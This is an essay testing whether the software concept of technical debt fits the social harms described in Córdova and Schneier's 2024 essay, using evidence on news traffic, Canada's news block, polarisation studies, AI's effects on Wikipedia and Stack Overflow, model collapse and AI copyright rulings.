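# Socio-technical debt: technical debt as a metaphor for the social harms of AI

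## Technical debt in software: the original case

Socio-technical debt is the long-term cost to a society of leaving one of its needs unaddressed. Córdova and Schneier (2024), in their *e-flux journal* essay *The Hacking of Culture and the Creation of Socio-Technical Debt*, took the idea from software engineering, where "technical debt" means the future cost of a design that is quicker now but makes later changes harder. They argue that societies have run up such a debt by letting technology companies reshape news and culture. Whether the comparison holds depends on how much of the software idea applies to societies.

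### WyCash

The idea of technical debt in software comes from Wyatt Software, a small company that in the early 1990s sold a program to managers of short-term investments. Pension funds, corporations and banks put billions of dollars into "cash" securities, most of which mature in under a year. Issuers and buyers negotiate these securities between themselves, so they vary widely and new kinds appear often. The program, WyCASH+, kept a portfolio's accounts and records, produced reports and did some analytical calculations. Ward Cunningham, who later built the first wiki, was one of its developers. *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), his short report to a programming conference, described how the team worked.

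Wyatt's programmers began with a working prototype and grew it piece by piece. The team was small enough for every member to keep a general knowledge of the whole program, about four megabytes of source code. They wrote in Smalltalk, which builds programs from fairly self-contained "objects" (a type of security, say), so they could rework one part without disrupting the rest. They revised or rewrote the mature parts many times. Cunningham reported that customers valued the company's responsiveness at least as much as the product's fit to their current needs. Wyatt therefore had a commercial reason to ship a feature before anyone there fully understood the securities it dealt with. Nobody could have fully specified that market in advance, and shipping something was a way to find out what the program should have been.

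Cunningham observed that immature code may work fine and satisfy the customer, but when a lot of it accumulates, programmers can no longer master the program. Each keeps to the part they know, and the product becomes hard to adapt. He compared this to borrowing: "Shipping first time code is like going into debt." A little debt speeds development, provided the team pays it back promptly with a rewrite. Until then, every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest, and enough debt can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill. The traditional alternative was the "waterfall" method, in which programmers work out the entire design in detail before they write any code. In the analogy, this meant paying in full up front, which Cunningham thought was worse for a market like his than borrowing and repaying promptly.

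Other people soon used the metaphor in a way Cunningham had not intended. In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, a video recorded in 2009, he recalled that he first used it to justify to his boss the time the team spent on refactoring, which is reorganising working code to match what the programmers have since learned. As long as the program did not match their current understanding of financial objects, the mismatch would keep slowing them down, and the lost time was the interest. Bloggers had read the metaphor as permission to write bad code now and do a good job later. "I'm never in favor of writing code poorly," Cunningham answered. He favoured code that reflects the programmers' best understanding of the problem at the time, even when that understanding is partial. They need such code to repay the debt, because they can only refactor code that is clean enough for them to see what its author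 was thinking. A team that keeps shipping and learning but never updates the program with what it has learned is like someone with a credit card whose whole income ends up going on interest.

Most engineers now use the term more loosely than that. Allman (2012), in *Managing Technical Debt*, counts skipped documentation, missing tests and a slow algorithm the programmer knows is inadequate as debt. He also notes that the debt careful people take on unknowingly, and recognise only once they see how they should have done the job, does not map easily onto a financial loan. This is a little awkward, since it is more or less what happened at Wyatt. Córdova and Schneier write of a willful failure to act, so they have the looser sense in mind, in which somebody knowingly takes a shortcut.

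### Principal and interest

The comparison relies mainly on two terms from banking, *principal* and *interest*. The principal is the work it would take now to replace the quick solution with a better one. The interest is the extra work that people do for as long as the quick solution stays in place. *Technical Debt* (Fowler, 2019) gives the example of a programmer who has to add a feature to a program with a confusing structure. The job takes six days, but would take four if the structure were clear. The two extra days are the interest, and the five days it would take to clear up the structure are the principal.

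Repaying the debt is not worthwhile for one feature, since five days of cleaning up and four of work make nine days, against six without the clean-up. Three similar features take 17 days with the clean-up and 18 without, and each further feature saves two more days. Whether to repay therefore depends on how much work is still to come in that part of the program. Fowler doubts that anyone can do this calculation well in practice, because nobody can measure programmers' productivity objectively and estimates are poor. He advises paying off the principal gradually, by cleaning up a bit whenever one has to work on that code anyway, so that the effort goes where changes are frequent.

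Technical debt creates extra work only when somebody has to work with the bad code, whereas a bank loan accrues interest as time passes. Fowler concedes that the metaphor fails on this point. A module that is very hard to change does no damage if nobody ever needs to change it. It is therefore possible to know that a program is badly structured without knowing whether the structure will ever create extra work.

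### When the repair never comes due

The same uncertainty bears on the decision to borrow in the first place. Suppose a firm wants to try out a new product. It can build the product carefully at a cost of 10, in weeks of work perhaps, or quickly at a cost of 4. The quick version will not stand up to growth, so if the product succeeds the firm must repair it later, at a cost of 12. If the product fails, the firm throws the code away. (The figures are invented; only their proportions matter.) Write *p* for the probability of success. The careful build costs 10 whatever happens. The quick build costs 4 for certain and a further 12 with probability *p*, which on average comes to

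4 + 12*p*.

This is less than 10 when *p*, the chance of success, is below one half. A firm that is sure of success should build carefully, since borrowing would cost it 16. A firm with one chance in four expects to spend 7 by borrowing and 10 by building carefully. If it borrows to try four such products and one succeeds, it spends 28 instead of 40, because it never has to make three of the four repairs.

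Technical debt, unlike a mortgage, can disappear without loss to a creditor, because nobody repairs abandoned code. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari (2026), in *Strategic Technical Debt*, explain that the firm borrows from its own future, so if the product fails, there is no future work on it to bear the debt. They credit Schmid (2013), in *A formal approach to technical debt decision making*, with a model of expected costs that already included the probability that the debt would have to be repaid. Li, Avgeriou and Liang (2015), in *A systematic mapping study on technical debt and its management*, reviewed 94 papers published by the end of 2013 and found the related notion of "interest probability" in eight of them. They also report Schmid's objection that technical debt has no standard unit of measurement, and that nobody can assign it an interest rate when the interest depends on future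 development.

The rule of one half is fragile, though. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari point out that careful work may be worth something even after a failure, if the firm can reuse parts of it in its next product. If the careful build leaves behind parts worth 4 more than whatever the firm could rescue from the quick one, the borrower loses that 4 whenever the product fails. The comparison becomes 4 + 12*p* + 4(1 − *p*) against 10, and the quick build is cheaper only when *p* is below one quarter. If the difference in reusable parts were worth more than 6, the quick build would not be cheaper at any value of *p*. Haste therefore suits an experiment much better when the firm would drop the whole idea after a failure than when it would change direction and carry on. This argument is theoretical, and they offer no data on how firms behave. The sum also leaves out any harm to people outside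 the firm, which would need its own term.

Allman describes a real bet of roughly this kind. CalMail, the email system at the University of California, Berkeley, was near capacity. The university planned to move to new technology, and its chief information officer, Shelton Waggener, decided against spending a million dollars on an upgrade that would be used for only 12 months. In November 2011, during an unusually heavy spike in use, one disk failed, then another shortly afterwards, and the system went down. If it had lasted the year, the university would probably have saved the million dollars. Waggener knew he was making a bet and took responsibility when he lost, but the outage also affected the people who relied on CalMail.

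Allman thinks the most pernicious difference between technical debt and an ordinary loan is that the person who takes on the debt can usually leave somebody else to deal with it. Employers reward developers for speed, and the developers may have moved to another project or company by the time the problems appear. Those problems then fall on the engineers who maintain the code, the help-desk staff and sometimes the customers. Technical debt is therefore like a firm borrowing from its own future only if one treats the firm as a single person, which is quite a strong assumption even inside a software company.

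### The limits of the term

Software researchers have tried to limit what the term covers. In April 2016, participants in a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, agreed on a definition. Their report, *Managing Technical Debt in Software Engineering* (Avgeriou, Kruchten and colleagues, 2016), defines technical debt as design or implementation choices that are expedient in the short term but can make future changes more costly or impossible. It calls the debt an "actual or contingent liability", where "contingent" covers repairs that may never be needed. It also limits the debt's impact to "internal system qualities, primarily maintainability and evolvability", meaning how easily programmers can maintain and extend the system. Harm to a program's users therefore falls outside the definition.

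The 2016 report also distinguishes what a shortcut saved at first from what a better solution would cost now. In the example above, these are 6 and 12. The two amounts can diverge because programmers keep building other code on top of the shortcut, and the longer they wait to replace it, the more of that code they have to revise.

Participants at a second Dagstuhl workshop in November 2024 kept the definition. In the workshop's manifesto, *Reframing Technical Debt*, Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues (2025) warn that "Not everything detrimental to a software engineering project is Technical Debt." They have seen broad use of the term cause confusion and hinder remedies. Their test is whether a problem incurs interest, so a flaw in the code that never makes a change harder does not count as technical debt.

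They had grounds for the warning. Of the papers that Li and colleagues reviewed, eleven counted ordinary defects as technical debt and four explicitly excluded them. Schmid (2013), in *On the limits of the technical debt metaphor*, granted that the metaphor had drawn attention to the field and made communication easier, but thought it was also sidetracking research when people stretched it too far. But Bill Curtis, of the software-analysis company CAST, told the 2016 seminar that managers apply the term to any flaw they will have to spend money on correcting, and that they do not care whether it fits Cunningham's original concept. He expected the strict and loose usages to coexist because they serve different audiences. That seems fair, and it leaves some room for looser usage in an essay for readers who are not engineers.

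Under the Dagstuhl definition, however, no social harm can be technical debt, because harm to a society is not an internal quality of any software system. Córdova and Schneier are offering an analogy, so this does not refute them, but it is where their analogy has the most to prove, since economists already classify such harms as *externalities*. An externality is a cost of an activity that falls on people who did not choose it and are not compensated, such as factory smoke that neighbours have to breathe. The factory's owner has not borrowed anything from the neighbours in the usual sense. Calling such a cost a debt adds the claim that somebody gained by putting off a repair that is still possible, and that the delay has a continuing cost.

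At Wyatt Software the borrower and the payer were, near enough, the same small company, and it could repay by rewriting its own code. For the social cases one has to ask about each part separately:

1. Who borrows, in the sense of deciding to put the work off?
2. What do they gain by doing so?
3. What would the repair cost now?
4. What do people pay in the meantime?
5. Who are the people who pay?
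6. Can anyone still repay the debt, or cancel it, as a firm does when it abandons a failed product?

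## The 2024 essay and its main example, the news industry

Córdova and Schneier spend about the first half of their essay on culture before they mention debt. They compare culture to a computer's operating system because it underlies people's dealings with one another and most people use it without noticing. Anyone who understands such a system can "hack" it, which here means exploiting its design to gain unauthorised control. A hack may do good or harm, and the practice is old. The CIA covertly supported abstract expressionism to promote the idea that capitalism was friendly to high culture, and advertisers used Santa Claus to sell Coca-Cola.

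On their account, platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok differ from these older cases because information flows both ways. A platform collects data on what each user does and uses it to choose content that will hold that user's attention, which produces more data. The company then sells advertisers access to its users. Older propaganda needed a message with broad appeal, but feeds are personal, so people have less culture in common. Power also moves from states to companies. Microsoft provides cybersecurity to governments, and Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, carries military communications in Ukraine. Such companies operate in many countries, and Córdova and Schneier think no regulator has the jurisdiction to restrain them effectively. These changes damage what they call social infrastructure, the institutions and places through which people meet, inform themselves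 and share a culture.

### A debt without a benefit

The essay calls this decay a debt, the eventual cost of "avoiding or not fully addressing social needs" now. It describes this as more than a mistake, because the debt comes from "willfully not addressing a social problem today" and leaving a much larger one for later. Its source for technical debt in software is the mapping study by Li, Avgeriou and Liang, and it never names Cunningham.

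Cunningham thought a little debt was useful if the team repaid it promptly, but Córdova and Schneier describe no debt worth taking on. They call the platforms' access to culture a "short-term trade-off", and they mention in passing that platforms let people connect and that a culture less tied to nationality can be more inclusive. But they never count these as benefits of the debt. This matters because whether a loan is good or bad depends on what the borrower did with the money. If the benefits are left out, every social problem that a government leaves alone looks like a bad loan.

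The two cases also differ in who owes the debt. At Wyatt Software, the programmers who took the shortcut had to live with it. Córdova and Schneier write that "Facebook did not accrue technical debt when it swallowed the news industry"; they say society did, by allowing it. An editor at Flipboard, a news-reading app, had earlier described a "journalistic debt" in Nieman Reports, a journalism magazine. Technology companies run up this debt when they disrupt the news business without understanding its values, and society pays it. In that version, the borrowers made identifiable decisions, such as hiring journalists only after the engineers and product managers. In the 2024 version, the borrower is society, which is hard to picture doing anything willfully. Córdova and Schneier do accuse governments of "neglecting" to regulate platforms and support news outlets, but neglect is not quite the same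 as a willful decision.

### Where the figures come from

The essay's main example is the news industry. Publishers came to rely on social media to send readers, and therefore revenue, to their websites. The platforms then changed their algorithms to show less news, traffic fell sharply, and many publications were at risk of closing. Society now has to find and fund new watchdogs over companies and governments, and it suffers more polarisation and radicalism.

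Publishers did depend on Facebook for traffic. The head of Chartbeat, a firm that measures web traffic, told Fortune (2015) that a third of the sites in its network, and about half of the largest fifth, got more traffic from Facebook than from Google. Publishers also had an early warning that this traffic was unreliable. Ingram (2016), in *Facebook Traffic to U.S. News Sites Has Fallen by Double Digits*, reported that visits from Facebook to some media companies had dropped by as much as 50 percent in one quarter.

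The example relies heavily on two statistics. One is Córdova and Schneier's claim that traditional news stories now make up only 3 percent of social media content. They cite The Economist's *As Facebook turns 20, social apps are being transformed* (2024), but that article gives 3 percent as the share of what people see on Facebook alone. The same figure had appeared a year earlier in a paper funded by Meta, Facebook's owner, while it was resisting laws that would make it pay publishers. Owen (2023) noted in Nieman Lab that the figure came from Meta's internal worldwide data for the 90 days to the end of August 2022. Meta's *New Analysis Shows News Industry Reaps Considerable Economic Benefit from Facebook* (2023) shows that it counts posts with links to news articles, so it would exclude a broadcaster's video with no link. Owen also noted that Facebook had put the share at about 4 percent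 in 2018. News was therefore a small part of the feed even when publishers depended heavily on it, so the 3 percent figure is poor evidence of a collapse.

The other statistic is that 66 percent of people aged 18 to 24 get their "news" from TikTok, Facebook and Twitter. The Economist article doesn't include this figure, so it presumably comes from the other piece they cite, by Ollie Davies in the *Guardian* (2023). The figure probably counts any use of these platforms for news, because surveys that ask for a main source find much lower shares. In the Reuters Institute's *The changing news habits and attitudes of younger audiences* (2022), 39 percent of this age group across 12 countries named social media as their main source, and 34 percent named news websites or apps.

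Córdova and Schneier were right about the direction of change, though. *Social networks, online video outweigh traditional media in 2026* (2026) reports that social media and video networks became the most widely used source of news worldwide for the first time in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, at 54 percent. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, reported that, in the same survey, 42 percent of 18- to 24-year-olds in selected large markets use TikTok for news.

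### What the demotion did to publishers

Facebook did make news less visible. The best evidence is from Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*. They collected 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations between 2016 and early 2025, with 7.9 billion user reactions, and compared them with posts by 21 non-news pages, such as those of Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League. They used reactions to estimate visibility because outsiders cannot see how often Facebook displays a post. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions to news fell by 78 percent, while reactions to the other pages rose by about as much. The news organisations had not posted less, and Facebook had not lost users. It is hard to explain this pattern by anything except the algorithm.

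The same researchers checked whether Americans had simply lost interest in news, and found that the number of monthly visitors to a subset of the outlets' websites stayed fairly stable. They used this to strengthen the case against the algorithm, but it is a difficulty for Córdova and Schneier's argument, which requires the demotion to have greatly reduced traffic to the websites too.

Data on referrals, meaning visits through a link on another site, point to a large loss with uneven effects. *Facebook's referral traffic for publishers down 50% in 12 months* (Majid, 2024) uses Chartbeat's figures for 792 news and media sites. Page views from Facebook fell 58 percent, from 1.3 billion in March 2018 to 561 million in April 2024. They halved in the last 12 months, so they must still have been about 1.1 billion in the spring of 2023, and most of the loss came in the year just before Córdova and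 Schneier published. Facebook's share of all the page views these sites got from search, social media and other outside links fell further, from 30 to 7 percent. Since the share fell faster than the number of page views from Facebook, the total must have grown, which means that these sites, taken together, were getting considerably more visits by other routes.

Small publishers fared worse than that average. For the 316 sites with fewer than 10,000 page views a day, Facebook referrals in 2024 were at 2 percent of their 2018 level, and visits from search and other social networks had also dropped. For top American news sites, the share of traffic from social networks fell from 11.5 percent in September 2020 to 6.5 percent three years later, according to *New York Times* figures repeated in Fordham University's *Media on Media*. A loss of that size hurts a large newspaper but would not by itself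 close it. Starting in 2020 also exaggerates the fall a little, because the pandemic and the presidential election had made that a record year for news, as Axios' *Social media news consumption slows globally* (2023) pointed out about a similar comparison.

Social referrals have stabilised in the last year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026), which put the fall over three years at 43 percent for Facebook and 46 percent for X, formerly Twitter. Publishers' newer worry is AI search. Facebook began showing more news and politics again in January 2025. By that November, its referrals were 9 percent higher than a year earlier worldwide and 23 percent higher in the United States, according to Press Gazette, though still 43 percent below their May 2023 level.

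The loss of advertising is the main rival explanation for the industry's trouble. Meta points out that American newspapers' daily circulation was falling long before the internet was in wide use, and that revenue from classified advertisements peaked in 2000, four years before Facebook existed. The report that Meta commissioned from NERA Economic Consulting also estimated that Facebook was worth only 1 to 1.5 percent of publishers' revenue. Meta had an obvious interest in a low figure, and an average is a poor guide to companies like BuzzFeed News, which relied on social media for its readers and closed. Reach, the largest commercial news publisher in Britain, lost 15 percent of its digital revenue in 2023 and blamed lower advertising prices as well as falling referrals from Facebook and Google. But the circulation and classified figures are not really in dispute, and they show that the demotion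 hit an industry that had been losing income for two decades. The demotion probably put some publishers out of business and made things worse for many others, but "cratering" describes the industry's decline over the whole period much better than it describes the effect of the algorithm.

### The Canadian block

Canada's experience is closer to an experiment, and it is relevant to the remedy as well as the harm. In June 2023 the Canadian parliament passed the Online News Act, which requires large platforms to negotiate payments to news organisations. Google agreed to pay $100 million a year into a fund for news organisations. Meta refused, and from August 9, 2023 it blocked all news on Facebook and Instagram for users in Canada. The block was still in force in April 2025 (Marketplace, 2025).

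The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024) compares the social media accounts of Canadian news outlets over the same few weeks of 2023 and 2024, before and after the block. Engagement (likes, comments and shares) fell by 85 percent on Meta's two platforms. Outlets did not make up the loss elsewhere, so their total engagement across five platforms fell by 43 percent. Of 770 outlets active on social media before the block, 215 had stopped posting on any platform a year later, and all but three of these were local. A later paper from the project, *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025), reports that engagement on Facebook fell by about 64 percent for national outlets and 85 percent for local ones.

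These are large effects on engagement, which is not the same as readership. Pixel Envy's blog post *Meta Restricted News in Canada One Year Ago* (2024) makes this point using estimates of website traffic from the analytics firm Semrush. Between June 2023 and June 2024, visits to the national broadcaster CBC's site fell by 6.7 percent and visits to the *Toronto Star* by 27.8 percent, while the *National Post* gained 20.4 percent. Semrush extrapolates from a panel of users, so the numbers are rough, but neither loss comes near 43 percent. The Observatory also had no comparison group, and some small outlets would presumably have stopped posting anyway. Even so, the loss could be abrupt for a local publisher that had put its effort into Facebook. Iain Burns, managing editor of Now Media Group in British Columbia, said in The Canadian Press' *Meta's news ban in Canada* (2024) that years of work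 on building an audience seemed to disappear in a day, and revenue fell with it.

The Observatory's survey of 1,463 adults found that only 22 percent of Canadians knew about the block. Most Facebook users still said they got news there. Some did, because members of political groups had begun posting screenshots of articles, and these screenshots drew about as much engagement as links had before. Canadians used Facebook and Instagram as much as before, so the block seems to have done Meta little harm.

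Canada's experience counts against the idea that governments ran up the debt by failing to regulate. Its government did regulate, and the immediate result for local news was worse than if it had done nothing. The threat of such laws may even have hastened platforms' retreat from news elsewhere. Axios' *Social media traffic to top news sites craters* (2023) listed regulatory pressure among the reasons platforms stopped promoting quality information. One could reply that Canada acted too late, once Meta no longer needed news, and that this is exactly how a debt grows. That reply is partly convincing, but it would need evidence that an earlier law would have worked better.

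### Polarisation

Córdova and Schneier treat rising polarisation and radicalism as one result of the change in how people get news. They offer no evidence for this claim, which is the weakest in the example.

Researchers have tested parts of it by changing people's feeds. Around the 2020 American election, Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut the content that users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The three-month experiment covered 23,377 people and had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party. Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed over the same three months. These users spent less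 time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their polarisation did not change significantly. Both teams collaborated with Meta.

A later experiment did find an effect. Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for ten days. Participants who saw more of these posts felt about two points colder towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw fewer felt about two points warmer. Testing the argument about news would require varying only the amount of professional news, which none of these experiments did. They also could not detect changes that take years or spread through a whole society, so they neither support nor refute Córdova and Schneier's claim.

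Survey data give it little support either. For the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2022*, Richard Fletcher measured how far each outlet's audience leans left or right of the national population, and combined the results into a score for each country. A score of 100 percent would mean that every outlet had a purely left-wing or purely right-wing audience. The United States scored 34 percent, Britain 25, Norway 15 and Germany 10, and none had moved by more than three points since 2016. The score measures who reads what, not how much people dislike each other, and the data stop before the steepest fall in Facebook traffic. But if filter bubbles had been dividing news audiences during those six years, some of that division ought to have appeared in the scores.

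### Main streets, museums and libraries

The essay's three shorter examples are e-commerce, museums and libraries, and it is difficult to find a technical shortcut in any of them. E-commerce draws customers away from main streets and malls, which leaves towns with fewer places to gather. Technology is at least the cause there, but shoppers who prefer to buy online have not put off any repair. Museums in the United States are short of money because younger philanthropists prefer to give to other causes. New York's libraries are in trouble because the mayor, Eric Adams, proposed severe budget cuts. The city retracted the steepest ones, but most of its libraries still cancelled social programmes and opened on fewer days. Of the three examples, the libraries fit the debt metaphor best, because a city government knowingly saved money now, residents lose services for as long as the cut lasts, and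 the city could restore the budget. But this is the ordinary debt of underfunding a public service, and it would exist without social media.

### Who owes what for the news

In Córdova and Schneier's account of news, the borrower is society, acting through governments that put off regulating platforms and supporting news outlets. By waiting, these governments presumably at least saved money and avoided a quarrel with powerful companies. But publishers borrowed too. They relied on Facebook's audience because that was quicker than finding readers who would come to them directly, and they suffered when Facebook changed its algorithm. This is much closer to the Wyatt Software case, since the people who took the shortcut also bore much of the harm. Publishers who avoided the shortcut are now in a better position. The Reuters Institute found in 2026 that subscription publishers with strong direct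 traffic could see a path to long-term profitability, while those dependent on advertising and print worried about sharp falls in revenue.

Nobody has a good figure for the principal. Google's $100 million a year is what one company agreed to pay in one country, and there is no reason to think it would rebuild Canadian local news. The clearest interest is the local reporting that people no longer come across. The Observatory estimated that Canadians see news about 11 million fewer times a day on Facebook and Instagram, although it had to convert engagement into views using ratios from American studies. Increased polarisation would be a far larger part of the interest if anyone could show that it was attributable to the debt.

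Readers are harmed as well as publishers, especially readers whose local outlet is no longer active. They took no part in the decisions of Meta or their government, and in Canada most of them do not know that anything has changed, so their loss looks more like an externality than a debt.

The debt can be partly repaid. Facebook's reversal in January 2025 restored some traffic without new institutions or public money, although Talaga and colleagues found that reactions recovered most for low-quality outlets. Reversing an algorithm change will not reopen closed newsrooms, and by 2026 most publishers planned to put less effort into Facebook. Society also cannot cancel the debt as a firm does when it drops a failed product, because it would still need someone to report on its government.

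## Cultural work as training data for AI

Only a few paragraphs of the 2024 essay discuss artificial intelligence. Córdova and Schneier argue that bigger models need more data, and that developers get it through "massive wholesale extractions of culture". Some of it comes from people who do not realise they are working. Google trains its image-recognition systems on people's answers to Recaptchas, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and Microsoft trains its models on conversations with Bing. Models can degrade when trained on text generated by other models, so text known to come from people becomes more valuable. Córdova and Schneier also argue that society increases its debt by ceding social and cultural infrastructure to technology monopolies.

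Córdova and Schneier do not explain why training as such would create a debt. The complaint about unpaid puzzle-solving is about wages. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) estimated in *Dazed & Confused* that people had spent 819 million hours on Recaptchas over 13 years, but this free labour did not postpone any repair. For training to create a debt, it would have to damage something that society will later need to fix. The obvious candidates are the sources of the training text.

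### Wikipedia

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views were about 8 percent lower than in the same months of 2024. It blamed generative AI and AI search summaries, according to Pew Research Center. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* adds that the foundation blamed social media too and had just revised how it tells people from bots.

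Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, estimated how much Google's AI Overviews reduced traffic to Wikipedia. Google began showing these AI-written answers above search results to users across the United States in May 2024, but Germany and France did not get them by default until 2025. The researchers compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with the German versions of the same articles. Between the five months before the launch and the eight months after it, average monthly visits from search engines fell by 15.7 percent for the English articles and 10.8 percent for the German ones. Relative to the German versions, the English articles lost about 5.5 percent of their search traffic due to AI Overviews (0.843 / 0.892 = 0.945). The French comparison gives a loss of 4.8 percent. Only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic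 comes from the United States, so the effect on people who saw the summaries was presumably larger.

A 5 percent loss is modest, and some of Wikipedia's troubles are older than AI chatbots. Henner (2026), a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire" in *Wikipedia at 25*. New registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, and Henner suspects that younger people scroll instead of searching. Total edits rose by 37 percent over the same period, and Henner thinks the encyclopedia has never been better. The damage so far is therefore to the supply of future editors. New editors typically start as readers who notice a mistake or a gap, and people who get Wikipedia's facts from a chatbot can't edit the article there.

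### Stack Overflow

Programmers answer one another's questions for free on Stack Overflow, and AI developers have used the site's archive to teach their models to code. The number of questions users asked fell from 1.86 million in 2020 to 1.34 million in 2022 and 109,000 in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

AI did not start this decline. Users had complained for years about hostile moderators, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the faster fall to June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. But the number of questions fell by 28 percent between 2020 and 2022 and by 92 percent between 2022 and 2025.

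Before-and-after comparisons like this still require caution. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice with 90 hobby communities, over the same six calendar months before and after ChatGPT's launch. The advice communities did not shrink, and the data rule out any decline larger than 3.4 percent. Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found apparent effects as large as the ones other researchers had published. Some kinds of community were already shrinking. Those for idle curiosity, for instance, were losing about 18 percent a year relative to the hobby groups. Three years at that rate comes to 45 percent, though, about half of what Stack Overflow lost, and it is hard to see what besides AI could account for the rest.

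Basic questions disappeared fastest. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, sorted questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7 percent three years after its launch, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 53.8 percent. They conclude that complex knowledge persists, but these percentages are shares of a rapidly shrinking total. If the Python proportions held for the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell from about 200,000 in 2022 to fewer than 60,000 in 2025.

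Society's need for those questions is less clear. Stack Overflow's archive still holds about 24 million questions, and an AI tool can often read a program's official documentation and run the code to see whether it works. If that is enough, Stack Overflow resembles a discontinued product that nobody has to repair. But somebody still has to run into the problems that the documentation leaves out and write them down.

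### Publishers' search traffic

Google searches sent a third fewer visits to publishers worldwide in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to Chartbeat data in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026). The fall since May 2023 was smaller, at 21 percent. If both figures cover the same sites, search traffic grew by about 18 percent between May 2023 and November 2024, the month of an American presidential election, so the one-year comparison starts from a high point.

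Nic Newman of the Reuters Institute wrote that it was unclear how much of the decline was due to AI Overviews, and that Google had largely left them off searches about hard news, according to Briefly's *AI Is Still Hammering News Sites, Google Search and Social Referrals Plunge*. The cause is also hard to identify for individual publishers. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider lost 55 percent of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21 percent of its staff, but that period began two years before AI Overviews launched.

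In early 2026, Agarwal and Sen recruited more than 1,000 people to install a browser extension that removed AI Overviews for a randomly chosen group and left Google unchanged for the rest. When an AI Overview appeared, it cut clicks on ordinary search results by 39.8 percent, but users did not rate their searches as any better. Chatbots send even fewer people to other websites. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) found that 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another website, compared with 31.1 percent of Google queries. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, since people also use ChatGPT for tasks that don't require a website, such as drafting a letter.

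Nearly all of this harm comes from the answers companies provide rather than from training. A website loses readers when a model's answer replaces a visit, and this would happen even if the company had paid for all the text it trained on. "Extraction" therefore seems to me too broad a word for this harm.

### Model collapse

The essay's warning about AI-made data cites a 2023 magazine article. The best-known experiment, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), appeared in *Nature* a month after the essay. The researchers further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They gave it short passages from those articles and had it continue each one, producing an artificial collection as large as the original. They then trained a fresh copy of OPT-125m on the artificial text and had it write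 the next collection, and so on for nine generations. Later generations predicted real Wikipedia text less well, and the ninth continued a passage about English church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 passages a model writes, and the next model is trained only on 1,000 such passages. There is about a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them contains the fact, in which case the next model cannot reproduce it.

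The damage was minor when Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of the real articles in the training data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) then compared the effects of replacing the old data at each generation and adding to it. In a simple statistical model, replacement adds the same amount of error every time, so *n* generations produce *n* times the original error. If the data accumulates, the *n*th batch is only 1/*n* of the pool and adds 1/*n*² as much error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the error levels off. The paper's experiments with language and image models also showed no collapse when the data accumulated. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024), however, argues mathematically that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

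Developers now make synthetic data on purpose. About 40 percent of the training mix for Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, was synthetic. Developers also have models write many solutions to a mathematics or programming problem and keep the ones that pass a check. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang et al., 2025) found that mixing one third AI-rephrased text with two thirds ordinary web text could make training five to ten times faster on large datasets. It also found that training only on AI-written textbooks gave worse results than training on web text.

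Córdova and Schneier were therefore right that human text keeps its value, but model collapse is mostly a risk for developers who discard that text. A company can train on its copy of the 2022 web indefinitely. Companies still want new text because that copy contains nothing about what has happened since, but they do not yet pay very much for it. PPC Land puts Reddit's revenue from data licensing at $36 million in one quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising.

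### Paying the owners

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The money was compensation for piracy. In June, Judge William Alsup had ruled that training on the books was fair use, which American copyright law allows without the owner's permission, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

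Other courts saw training differently. Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had brought too little evidence, but he thought training would often be unlawful where it flooded the market with competing works. A Delaware court had already rejected Ross Intelligence's fair use defence for using Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a rival research tool. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics. These were all first-instance rulings, and they depended on different facts. In 2026, Agarwal and Sen still treated the legality of AI summaries as an open question.

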